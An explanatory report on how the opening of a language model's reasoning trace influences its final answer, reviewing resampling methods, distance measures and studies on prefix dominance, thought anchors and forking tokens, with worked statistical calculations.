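# Thought anchors and prefix dominance: how the opening of a reasoning trace shapes what follows

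## What a reasoning trace is and how its opening can shape the rest

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The text between the question and the final answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model writes the trace in order, and each new word depends on all the text before it, so an early mistake can damage everything that follows. The part of the trace written up to a given point is called the prefix, and a short prefix is called the opening.

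Two terms for this kind of influence date from 2025. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (Luo et al., May 2025) coined "Prefix Dominance Trap" for the difficulty models have in recovering from a short, poor beginning. Accuracy fell by nearly 20 points when models had to continue from the first 15% of a failed response. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., June 2025) introduced the term in its title for sentences with outsized influence on the later reasoning or the final answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses Luo's phrase as an adjective, describing deliberation after an early wrong commitment as "prefix-dominant". The two terms differ in scope, since a thought anchor can appear anywhere in a trace and an opening can do harm without containing any single decisive sentence.

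### One token at a time

A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Given the sum 47 + 38, a model might write: "7 + 8 = 15. Write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 85." Dalton (2026) collected real traces of this kind, on sums of up to six digits, from successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*.

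The model produces such a text by repeating one operation. The network reads the question and the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, a step that *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) sets out formally. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token:

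p(y₁ … yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

An autoregressive language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, so an experimenter can stop a trace anywhere and sample a new ending from that point. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states this left-to-right factorization in general form.

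Sampling temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. Suppose that after "7 + 8 =" the score of "15" is 2 higher than the score of "14", and that no other token matters. At temperature 1, the model writes "15" 88% of the time and "14" 12% of the time. At temperature 0.6 the split is 97 to 3, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the top token, which is known as greedy decoding. Many experiments also apply a top-p limit, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. With temperature 0.6 and that limit, "14" is excluded, so the model can't make the error at this point. Bogdan and colleagues used these settings (0.6 and 0.95), whereas Luo and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 to get varied continuations. Any measured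 effect of an opening therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

The model cannot delete a token it has written. If it writes "7 + 8 = 14", it can correct the mistake only by writing more text, and the mistake stays in its context while it does so.

### Attention in outline

The network uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each position, a small component called an attention head gives the current token and every earlier one a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to their weights and passes the result on. For example, while the model works out the tens digit of 47 + 38, one head might put 0.6 of its weight on "carry 1" and spread the remaining 0.4 over everything else.

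Many heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The network stacks them in layers, so later layers work on what earlier layers have gathered. The model that Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied, DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 48 layers and 1,920 heads, so no single number measures how much it attends to a sentence. A large weight also does not guarantee a large effect, since a head may gather information that makes no difference to the next token. An early sentence can also affect the ending indirectly, by changing a middle sentence that the ending draws on.

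### Why continuing from a prefix is a causal test

An observed association is usually weak evidence of a cause. A barometer falls before a storm because air pressure drives both, so pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. Causal theory calls pushing the needle an intervention. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves all the other conditional probabilities unchanged.

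Prefixes escape the barometer problem. For a given question, model and sampling settings, the probabilities of the next token depend on the text so far and on nothing else. The network's internal state is itself a function of that text, and each random draw is independent of the last. No hidden factor remains that could have produced the prefix and also go on to influence what comes after it. Whether the model wrote "7 + 8 = 14" by itself or an experimenter pasted it in, the continuations come from the same distribution. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the condition as

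P(sₜ | do(s₍<ₜ₎), q) = P(sₜ | s₍<ₜ₎, q)

where q is the question, sₜ the next step, s₍<ₜ₎ all the steps before it, and "do" marks steps that someone has set instead of observed. Yu and colleagues need this as a condition for their causal analysis. For a model that samples token by token it holds by construction.

Reasoning text can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model answers correctly without it. On ten of Dalton's sums, an early training stage of the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer, although both that stage and the final one answered correctly when they wrote no reasoning. Dalton then gave each stage the complete wrong reasoning and let it supply the answer. The early stage repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the final stage repeated it seven times and recovered three times. Ten problems is a small sample, and these were whole traces rather than openings,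 but the text led the models away from answers they could otherwise reach. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a navigating model. It replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed passage in favour of a right turn and kept the images, instructions and parameters the same, so any change in the decision had to come from the passage.

The equality holds for the whole prefix but not for a single sentence within it. Suppose that traces containing the word "Wait" end in wrong answers more often than others. Earlier confusion may have caused both the word and the wrong answer. To test the sentence's effect, an experimenter has to keep everything before it the same and vary only that sentence. Pooling traces from different questions adds another common cause, the difficulty of the question. Even if the text affects the answer, it may not be a truthful account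 of how the model reached that answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction explicitly.

### Rollouts, values and forced answers

A rollout is one sampled continuation from a given prefix to a final answer. The trace a user sees is a single rollout from the question. Bogdan and Macar note in an Alignment Forum summary of their work that one sample poorly represents the distribution it came from. Resampling means drawing many rollouts from the same prefix and counting how often each final answer appears. The share of rollouts that reach each answer estimates its probability given that prefix, and these probabilities together form the outcome distribution.

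*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a single token can change a model's likely answer. Asked about the current British head of state, the model will probably answer Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024.

A prefix can often be summarized by a single number, its value, which is the probability that a rollout from it reaches a chosen answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen answer and 0 otherwise. It estimates the value as the share of 50 rollouts that reach that answer. The chosen answer may be the correct one or the one the original trace gave. Suppose the correct answer is 85, and 90% of rollouts from a prefix end in 85 and 10% in 75.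 The prefix's value is 0.9 for the correct answer, but 0.1 for the original trace's answer if that trace ended in 75.

The value of a prefix is the average of the values it could have one step later, weighted by the probability of each possible step. Suppose a model working out 47 + 38 has written "Write 5" and adds "carry 1" with probability 0.75 (the numbers here are invented). If the value is 0.9 with the carry and 0.5 without it, the value before this step is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Writing the carry therefore raises the value by 0.1, and leaving it out lowers the value by 0.3. Du and colleagues call this change the advantage of a step. Weighted by the probability of each step, the advantages always average to zero. When a model is already very likely to succeed, no step can raise the value much, though an unlucky one can still lower it a lot.

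To get a forced answer, the experimenter cuts the trace off, appends a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's immediate answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence of a trace. Unlike a rollout, a forced answer doesn't let the model finish its reasoning, and the two methods can give very different results. When Dalton cut off traces for sums two-thirds of the way through, the early and final training stages gave the right forced answer on only 19% and 17% of their own traces, although 90% and 97% of those same traces had originally ended correctly. Each full trace is one rollout from its own two-thirds point, so the average value there was roughly 0.9 or more. Dalton suggests that half-finished working pulls the model towards intermediate quantities. After "Write 5, carry 1", for example, a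 model that must answer immediately may well give 5 or 15.

### Measuring the distance between two outcome distributions

An experimenter measures how much a prefix or a sentence matters by comparing two outcome distributions. In the example, P is the distribution with the carry (85 with probability 0.9, 75 with probability 0.1), and Q is the distribution without it (85 and 75 with probability 0.5 each).

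Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. With only two possible answers, it equals the change in either answer's probability, here 40 percentage points.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with weights from the first distribution:

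KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It is not symmetric, and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.51, so readers need to check the order of the distributions before comparing figures across papers. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution with the sentence replaced first and the one with the sentence present second. Dalton, who applies the measure to next-token probabilities, puts the undisturbed distribution first.

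Total variation distance and KL divergence can rank the same changes differently. If the probability of the answer 85 falls from 0.6 to 0.5, or from 0.99 to 0.89, the total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. The KL divergence, taken with the later distribution first, is about 0.02 for the fall from 0.6 and 0.17 for the fall from 0.99, because it gives heavy weight to a rare answer becoming more common. If the earlier distribution gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability in the later one, the KL divergence is infinite. This happens easily when both distributions are counts from a limited number of rollouts.

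### Four claims that need separate evidence

Testing whether an opening changes the answer requires sampling multiple continuations (rollouts) from that opening and from an alternative, which can be another opening or none, then comparing how often each answer occurs. The size of the effect depends on the alternative chosen. Even if the results differ, this comparison does not show which sentences in the opening are responsible. Several sentences may each contribute a little, or they may repeat the same mistaken assumption, so that replacing any one of them makes no difference.

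The claim that a sentence changes the answer is narrower, and it doesn't depend on the sentence coming early. Du and colleagues describe a geometry trace in which step 305, which questioned the coordinates of one point, raised the probability of the trace's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. A similarly worded self-check at step 220 did not change that probability.

The claim "later tokens attend to this sentence" describes weights inside the network. Bogdan and colleagues use attention to look for important sentences, but they note that the weights do not necessarily imply causal links. A model may attend to "carry 1" many times in a trace that would have reached 85 without it.

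Saying that an answer was already settled by some point in a trace means that the text after that point no longer changes it. The opening may have settled the answer, but so may a sentence halfway through or the question alone. Du and colleagues found that 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards with its thinking mode off, and 61% with it on. The outcome of those responses was still not certain, but the opening had less left to determine. The method of measurement also matters. Scalena and colleagues warn that the cue used to force an answer itself pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.

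## Continuing from a fixed opening to see how much it decides

The simplest way to test an opening is to take it from a complete response. An experimenter samples several responses to a question, picks one, and keeps only its first part. The model then continues from that text many times, and the share of correct continuations estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that opening. The experimenter compares this share with the model's accuracy on the same question without the opening. If the share is lower, the opening has made failure more likely.

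A high success rate after a fixed opening may only mean that the question is easy, so it needs to be compared with the success rate from a fresh start. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) makes this comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. For a 32-billion-parameter model, continuations from the first 10% of a trace scored only 1.4 points above the accuracy of a majority vote over eight fresh attempts, and continuations from half the trace scored 6.4 points above it. The model could already solve most of these problems from a fresh start, so the early text could add little to its score.

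### The measurement behind "prefix dominance"

The figure of nearly 20 points comes from a small experiment by Luo and colleagues in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*. They tested models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series and QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. Each model answered every question 32 times. For each model, they chose ten questions that it had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and randomly picked one wrong response to each. They kept the first 15% of each response's tokens and sampled 16 continuations from each opening at temperature 1, for a total of 160 continuations per model.

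The drop was similar in every model Luo and colleagues tested, and was 19.88 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Openings of the same length from correct responses helped but did not guarantee success, with the 14B model scoring 74.38%. In a further test on ten questions, with wrong openings twice as long, the same model scored only 28.75%. They conclude that self-correction in these models is limited, since a model that corrected itself well would recover from a poor start. Most of their paper is about a remedy in which parallel attempts exchange short summaries.

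Ten openings per model is very few. With 16 continuations, the estimated value of one opening has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. Averaging over all 160 continuations reduces that error to about 4 points, but the choice of questions and openings adds a larger uncertainty. Suppose the measured drop varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average over ten questions then has a standard error of about 8 points, and a 95% interval around a 20-point drop runs from roughly 2 to 38. The similar result in several models makes a true drop of zero unlikely, though all the models' questions came from the same 30 problems. With the same amount of compute, 160 openings with one continuation each would have given a more precise average. Many continuations per opening are useful for estimating the value of each particular opening.

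Three details of the set-up could also change the size of the drop:

- **Where the cut falls.** Luo and colleagues describe the opening in one place as the first 15% of each selected response and in another as 15% of the average response length. These differ if wrong responses run longer than correct ones, because 15% of a long response is a longer opening.
- **Temperature.** The continuations used temperature 1, but the general setting for ordinary responses in the paper was 0.6. If the baseline used the lower temperature, some of the drop may have nothing to do with the openings.
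- **The remaining budget.** A continuation that shares a token limit with its opening has less room to finish than a fresh attempt. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, met the same problem when they restarted coding agents partway through a task. They repeated some restarts with the full budget of steps, to separate the loss of time from the loss of good prospects.

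### What a drop in accuracy measures

A 20-point drop is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. The following calculation, original to this report, converts the drop into the share of the outcome that the opening has already decided.

Take one question that the model answers correctly with probability p, and let V be the value of an opening. Over all the openings the model might write, V averages p. An opening of value V goes on to fail with probability 1 − V, so low-value openings turn up more often among wrong responses than among responses in general. Weighting each opening by its chance of failure gives the mean value of openings cut from wrong responses:

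E[V(1 − V)] / (1 − p) = (p − E[V²]) / (1 − p) = p − Var(V) / (1 − p)

The last step uses E[V²] = p² + Var(V). The expected drop is therefore Var(V)/(1 − p). A response scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, so the total variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). Dividing the drop by p gives

drop / p = Var(V) / (p(1 − p))

which is the share of the outcome variance that the opening fixes. The share is 0 if every opening has the same value, and 1 if every opening guarantees either success or failure.

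Suppose p = 0.5, and continuations are correct 70% of the time from half of all openings and 30% of the time from the other half. Of the wrong responses, 30% began with the better kind of opening and 70% with the worse kind. Continuations from openings cut from wrong responses are then correct with average probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This is 0.08 below p, so the opening accounts for 0.08/0.5 = 16% of the variance. Although the two kinds of opening differ by 40 percentage points in accuracy, chance later in the trace accounts for the other 84%.

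A 20-point drop from an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.2/0.6, or about a third. On that reading, the opening matters a great deal, but two-thirds of the variance is still undecided when the model has written 15% of its response. A model that continues from the opening of a failed response would still get the right answer 40% of the time.

Openings from correct responses provide a check. Their mean value is E[V²]/p = p + Var(V)/p, so the difference between correct and wrong openings is

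Var(V)/p + Var(V)/(1 − p) = Var(V) / (p(1 − p))

This difference equals the share, so the baseline isn't needed. In the example, accuracy is 0.58 after correct openings and 0.42 after wrong ones, so the difference is again 16%. With p = 0.6 and a drop of 0.2, the formula gives 73.3% accuracy after correct openings, close to the 74.38% that Luo and colleagues report for the 14B model. This match is weak support at best, because 0.6 is an assumed accuracy and the correct openings may have come from different questions.

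The calculation assumes one question, identical sampling settings for the baseline and the continuations, and a cut whose position doesn't depend on how the response turned out. Using several questions does little harm if each contributes one opening. The average drop divided by the average accuracy is then an average of the questions' shares, with more weight on the questions the model usually gets right. The difference between correct and wrong openings gives the plain average. Cutting each response at 15% of its own length breaks the third assumption, because the cut then depends on how long the response turned out to be. If wrong responses are longer, their openings are longer too and have had more time to go wrong, which would tend to enlarge the drop. Cutting every response after the same number of tokens avoids this problem.

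One opening can be worse than another even if neither contains a mistake. For example, one may begin a short algebraic solution and another a long count of cases, and the second will fail more often even if every line in it is true. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure how well a model corrects errors.

The other consequence is that as an opening grows, its value can only spread further from p on average, until it is exactly 0 or 1 at the end of the response. In any model, accuracy after wrong openings must therefore fall to zero as the cut moves towards the end, so the decline alone is not evidence of a special weakness at the start. It is more informative to compare the share of the outcome's variance that the opening has fixed with the share of the trace it takes up. If the outcome settled at an even pace, the first 15% of a trace would fix 15% of the variance, which at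 p = 0.6 means a drop of 9 points. Luo and colleagues measured about twice that, but they used so few openings that a true drop of 9 points remains possible for any single model.

### A larger measurement

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on many more questions. The paper is mainly about training models on the openings of failed responses, but it also reports results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without that training. The researchers used 131 questions from MATH-500 on which each of the five models they compared had produced at least one correct and one wrong response in 32 attempts. For each question, they cut one wrong response at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and drew 32 continuations from each opening. They then did the same with correct responses.

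At the 30% cut, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.3% after wrong openings and rose to 70.3% after correct ones. Under the same assumption about spread as before, the standard error of the 12-point drop is only about 2 points, so openings clearly affect this model's answers. But they don't dominate, because the 32-point gap between correct and wrong openings means that the first 30% of a response fixed about 32% of the outcome variance, almost exactly in proportion to its length. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the models and the difficulty of the questions both differ.

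The same figures suggest that openings matter more on hard questions. Dividing the drop by the baseline accuracy gives 24%, an average that gives more weight to questions the model usually solves. Dividing the gain after correct openings by the baseline failure rate gives 40%, an average that gives more weight to questions it usually fails. The two percentages would be equal for a single question. Cutting each response at a percentage of its own length could also make them differ, but longer wrong openings would tend to raise the first percentage rather than the second.

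All these comparisons treat the opening as a block, but *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaces only the first token of an existing trace and keeps the rest of the prefix unchanged. First tokens that usually go with long reasoning made the remaining reasoning longer, and those that usually go with short reasoning made it shorter. The first token therefore has some effect apart from the text it normally leads to. The experiment measured length rather than correctness, and the model may rarely write such altered prefixes itself.

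### The first step and the final answer

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the first reasoning step influences the final answer more than any other step. It supports this with three experiments on AIME questions from 2024 and 2025.

In the first experiment, Liao and colleagues divided traces from five models into steps and measured how similar each step was to the conclusion the model wrote after its reasoning. They turned each passage into a vector with a small language model and compared the directions of the vectors. The first step was the most similar, and similarity then fell sharply and stayed low. They had removed text that merely restated the question, and a second similarity measure gave the same pattern. But similarity is weak evidence of influence. A first step and a conclusion both tend to describe the problem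 as a whole, while a step in the middle may check one case or simplify one expression. The experiment changed nothing in the traces, so it can't show whether the first step shaped the conclusion or simply covered the same ground.

The second experiment compared the model's final answer with the answer it was forced to give after the first step. A step ended where the model wrote "Alternatively", and the first step counted as correct if the forced answer was correct. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 traces per question and excluded questions that the model always or never solved, which left 38 questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Final accuracy was 40% lower after an incorrect first step, and the correlation between the two answers' correctness was 0.60.

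The correlation mixes the effect of the first step with the difficulty of the question. Suppose a model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its forced answers are right at the same two rates, and the forced and final answers to each question are independent. Pooled over both questions, the correlation is still 0.64. Liao and colleagues partly deal with this by sorting questions into three groups by accuracy. The gap was 43% in the hardest group, where accuracy ran from 0 to 33%, and 33% in the easiest. If these gaps are in percentage points, the 43-point gap is larger than the hardest group's 33-point range of accuracy, so differences in difficulty can't explain all of it, and some of the association must hold between traces of the same question.

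Even so, an "incorrect" first step in this experiment need not contain an error, because the model may not have got far enough to answer. In the paper's example, the problem is to count the ways to colour the sides of a two-by-two grid of squares. In the first step, the model restates the conditions, correctly counts 12 line segments and considers treating the problem as a graph. Liao and colleagues list two mistakes in this step: an unnecessary abstraction, and the assumption that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true of such a grid. An answer forced at that point would probably be wrong however sound the start was. The association is still useful for prediction, and Liao and colleagues use the quality of early text to decide which attempts to abandon.

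In the third experiment, Liao and colleagues intervened by giving each model two versions of a first step, one correct and one with a wrong number, and letting it continue its reasoning from the word "Alternatively". The wrong number differed from the correct answer by 1 or 10.

| Model | Accuracy after the correct version (%) | Accuracy after the wrong version (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
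| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4 | 64.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0 | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 | 78.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.2 |

The drops are large, especially for the 7B model, but the inserted text was the conclusion of a finished, correct response, moved to the start of the reasoning. Liao and colleagues removed the boxed answer and the sentences that repeated it, yet their example still ends with the result. A geometry solution that ends with m = 100, n = 13 and m + n = 113 is changed to end with m + n = 103, so the model sees a complete solution with a wrong total on its last line. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a stated wrong answer influences the model, rather than how an early mistake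 affects the reasoning that follows. Using text from another point in the response also raises separate problems.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) generalizes this explanation, proposing that when a model reads a finished chain of reasoning, its answer depends mainly on any answer written there and less on the steps before it. If so, most of the damage from changing 113 to 103 would come from the number being the stated answer, whether it appeared in the first step or the last.

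A test on arithmetic problems helps separate the effect of the stated answer from that of the rest of the text. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) gave traces with wrong answers to a second model from the same family and asked it to repair them. The second model repeated the original wrong answer 74.3% of the time with the full trace, 31.8% with a shortened prefix selected by a method meant to withhold unreliable steps, and 12.8% with the question alone. Most of the increase over the question-only rate therefore came from the text that the method removed. The remaining prefix still more than doubled that rate, and in one documented case the second model reproduced the wrong answer although the prefix contained neither the faulty calculation nor its result. The second model read the trace as material to repair, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a model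 that continues its own reasoning.

### Where failures begin

The experiments so far fix an opening and examine what follows. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead start from failed traces and look for where each one went wrong. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AMC and AIME competition problems. They split each trace at its paragraph breaks and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether each segment was valid, and humans checked the quality of the labels. They defined a failure onset as an invalid segment that directly followed a valid one. Over 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces contained exactly one invalid segment.

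The measure is biased towards early positions, so this is weaker evidence that openings decide failures than it looks. Zhu and colleagues also found that wrong traces were much longer than correct ones, mostly because the model kept writing after the error. An error in segment 10 is halfway through a 20-segment trace, but in the first 10% if the model goes on to write 100 segments. Some of the concentration of errors near the start therefore reflects how much the model writes afterwards. The error's position in tokens, or in segments from the start, would be easier to interpret.

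Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model could still have succeeded. They kept each failed trace up to the last valid segment before the onset and sampled several continuations. At least one continuation reached the correct answer in just over 20% of cases. They take this as evidence that many failures come from one unlucky step rather than from missing knowledge. That conclusion is reasonable for those traces, but the percentage depends on the number of continuations. If each continuation from a prefix has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with four continuations and 56% with 16.

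In the other cases, nearly 80%, the model failed in every continuation from a prefix that the judge considered entirely valid. The labelled error can't be the only cause, because the experimenters had removed it. The model may have already gone wrong before that error, or it may have been unable to solve the question at all. The second explanation is plausible because the model is small and solved only 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and 13.3% of the AIME 2025 problems in the same paper. Comparing these continuations with fresh attempts at the same questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

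Shen and colleagues checked labels of this kind against measured values, though for coding agents rather than written reasoning. A coding agent works through a task in steps, such as reading a file or running a test. The researchers restored the computer to its state at many points in each failed run, restarted the agent from each point, and counted how often it completed the task. This took 15,576 restarts for 47 failed runs of one agent, or about 331 per run. Four language models separately read each run and marked the first mistake.

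The marked steps seldom matched the points where the agent's chances fell. At 107 of the 162 marked steps (66%), the estimated chance of success did not drop. Only 7 marks fell on the step or short interval with the largest loss. Another 67 came before it and 88 after it, including 43 when the run was already almost certain to fail. Two of the four judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the test can miss a small drop, so a step with no measured drop may still have had an effect. But of the 95 distinct steps that Shen and colleagues tested directly, only 4 showed a loss of 20 points or more. These results are a reason for caution about the 85% figure, because a judge may correctly identify the first false statement in a trace without identifying the point where the chance of a correct answer fell.

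The measured curves also show that failures take different forms. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion if the loss is more spread out. About two-thirds of the judges' marks were on eroding runs. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, give examples of cliffs in mathematical reasoning. They cut failed traces of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and drew 16 continuations from each. In the traces they plot, the success rate is high from the early prefixes, then drops sharply and stays low, so the model still had a good chance after the openings of these failed responses. The plotted traces are illustrations and don't establish how common the pattern is. They show why an average can mislead, since many sudden drops at different places would average out to a smooth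 decline like the one Kim and colleagues found.

Even a long prefix often doesn't determine the final answer, especially when the original answer was wrong. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut responses after 75% of their tokens and had the model finish each one again. They tested five models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, counting only questions with both correct and wrong responses. Depending on the model and question set, the model repeated its original answer 45% to 95.5% of the time when that answer was correct, and 14% to 61.7% of the time when it was wrong. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it repeated wrong answers less than half the time, though it could replace one wrong answer with another.

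Some failures happen late. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks the state of each solution as Qwen3-8B works through planning and puzzle tasks. Depending on the task, about 15% to 31% of the failing traces reached a complete correct solution before going wrong, so their openings had not prevented the model from finding the right answer.

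## Resampling from each sentence to find the ones that change the answer

To find the decisive point in a reasoning trace, an experimenter can resample continuations from every position and look for places where the distribution of outcomes changes sharply. Continuing only from a fixed opening doesn't show which part of the opening mattered, and it misses anything that happens later.

### Forking tokens

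In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues applied resampling to single tokens. Their forking tokens hypothesis is that replacing one token with another that the model might well have written can greatly change the rest of the text. An absurd word would change almost any story, so they tested only likely alternatives, with at most ten at each position and each having a probability of at least 5%.

They worked with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models, and took one response to each question. At every token, they substituted each likely alternative in turn, sampled 30 completions, and had a second model extract the final answers. Analyzing one response took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so they covered only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

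One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, an actress born in 1967, and the outcome distribution collapsed onto that wrong answer. In a physics question, the jump came at the first digit of the stated result. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%, although the equation it had just written worked out to 8.9, not the 9.8 it chose. Such a fork reveals little about the reasoning, since the token is already part of the answer. Some forks were harder to explain, such as one in an arithmetic problem where the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

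Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to detect sudden changes in the outcome distribution along each response. They found at least one change in 63% of responses to a task that required joining the last letters of four names, 27% to 43% of responses on the four mathematics and question-answering tasks, 7% of short stories, and none of the coin-flip responses. In three tasks most of the changes came in the middle of the response, and three tasks also had many near the end, so the changes were not confined to the opening.

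Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how easily the model could have left the path it took. At each position, they added up the probabilities of all the alternative tokens that would have moved the outcome distribution a long way. With two possible answers, their threshold amounts to a shift of about 42 percentage points. On every task, the average chance of reaching the end of a response without drawing any such token was between 13% and 33%. Small risks accumulate, so ten positions with a 15% risk each are enough to lower this chance to about 20%.

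But these survival rates look too low. The average for coin flips was 20%, yet no response on that task had a sudden change, and most responses without a sudden change stayed confident in one answer throughout. Suppose the model starts with a 95% probability of answering "Yes". If it had an 80% chance of moving to a path where the probability of "Yes" is at most 58%, the overall probability of "Yes" could be at most roughly 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 66%, not 95%.

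The mismatch may come from how Bigelow and colleagues weighted their samples. Likely completions already appear more often in a sample, but the researchers also weighted each completion by its probability. A 50-token completion with a typical probability of 0.9 per token then counts about 360 times as much as one with 0.8, so one or two of the 30 completions can determine the estimate. Forking tokens exist, as the actress example shows, but the experiment doesn't reliably show how common they are.

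### Tokens or sentences

A token is the smallest unit at which a trace can fork, and the model's probabilities supply a list of alternatives. But resampling at every token takes a lot of compute on long traces. The traces Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences, or about 29 tokens per sentence. If each rollout generates half a trace on average, drawing 100 rollouts at every sentence takes about 30 million tokens per trace. Drawing 100 at every token would take nearly 900 million, even without a separate set of rollouts for each alternative.

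Sentences are also easier to interpret than paragraphs. A paragraph may contain several steps, but a sentence often expresses only one, which a researcher can label as a plan or a calculation.

Resampling only at sentence boundaries loses some detail, because the change in a prefix's value across a sentence is the sum of the changes across its tokens, and opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a model that is stuck on a poor method writes "Alternatively", which raises the value from 0.4 to 0.6, and then finishes the sentence by choosing another poor method, which lowers it to 0.4 again. The net change across the sentence is zero, which hides the effect of the first token. *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the token-level method to a reasoning model's answers to multiple-choice questions, so that readers can inspect the effect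 of each token.

### How to calculate a sentence's importance

The procedure that Bogdan and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Take a finished trace and split it into sentences.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence under test, Sᵢ, and sample 100 rollouts. In each one the model writes a sentence of its own, Tᵢ, and continues to a final answer.
3. Cut the trace just after Sᵢ and sample 100 rollouts. The same set serves as the "before" set for the next sentence, so each position needs only one new set.
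4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions. The result is the sentence's resampling importance.
5. Discard the rollouts from step 2 in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ, and calculate the divergence again. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(Sᵢ) = KL( P(answer | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ P(answer | Sᵢ) )

The filter in step 5 matters most for sentences that the model nearly always writes. Without it, most replacements would repeat the original and bring the two distributions closer together, so the sentence would score close to zero however much the answer depended on it. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of such sentences. Sampling noise could cause that, but otherwise the score should be too low.

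To decide whether a replacement sentence differs from the original, Bogdan and colleagues convert each into a vector with a small language model and calculate the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median for pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of replacements count as different.

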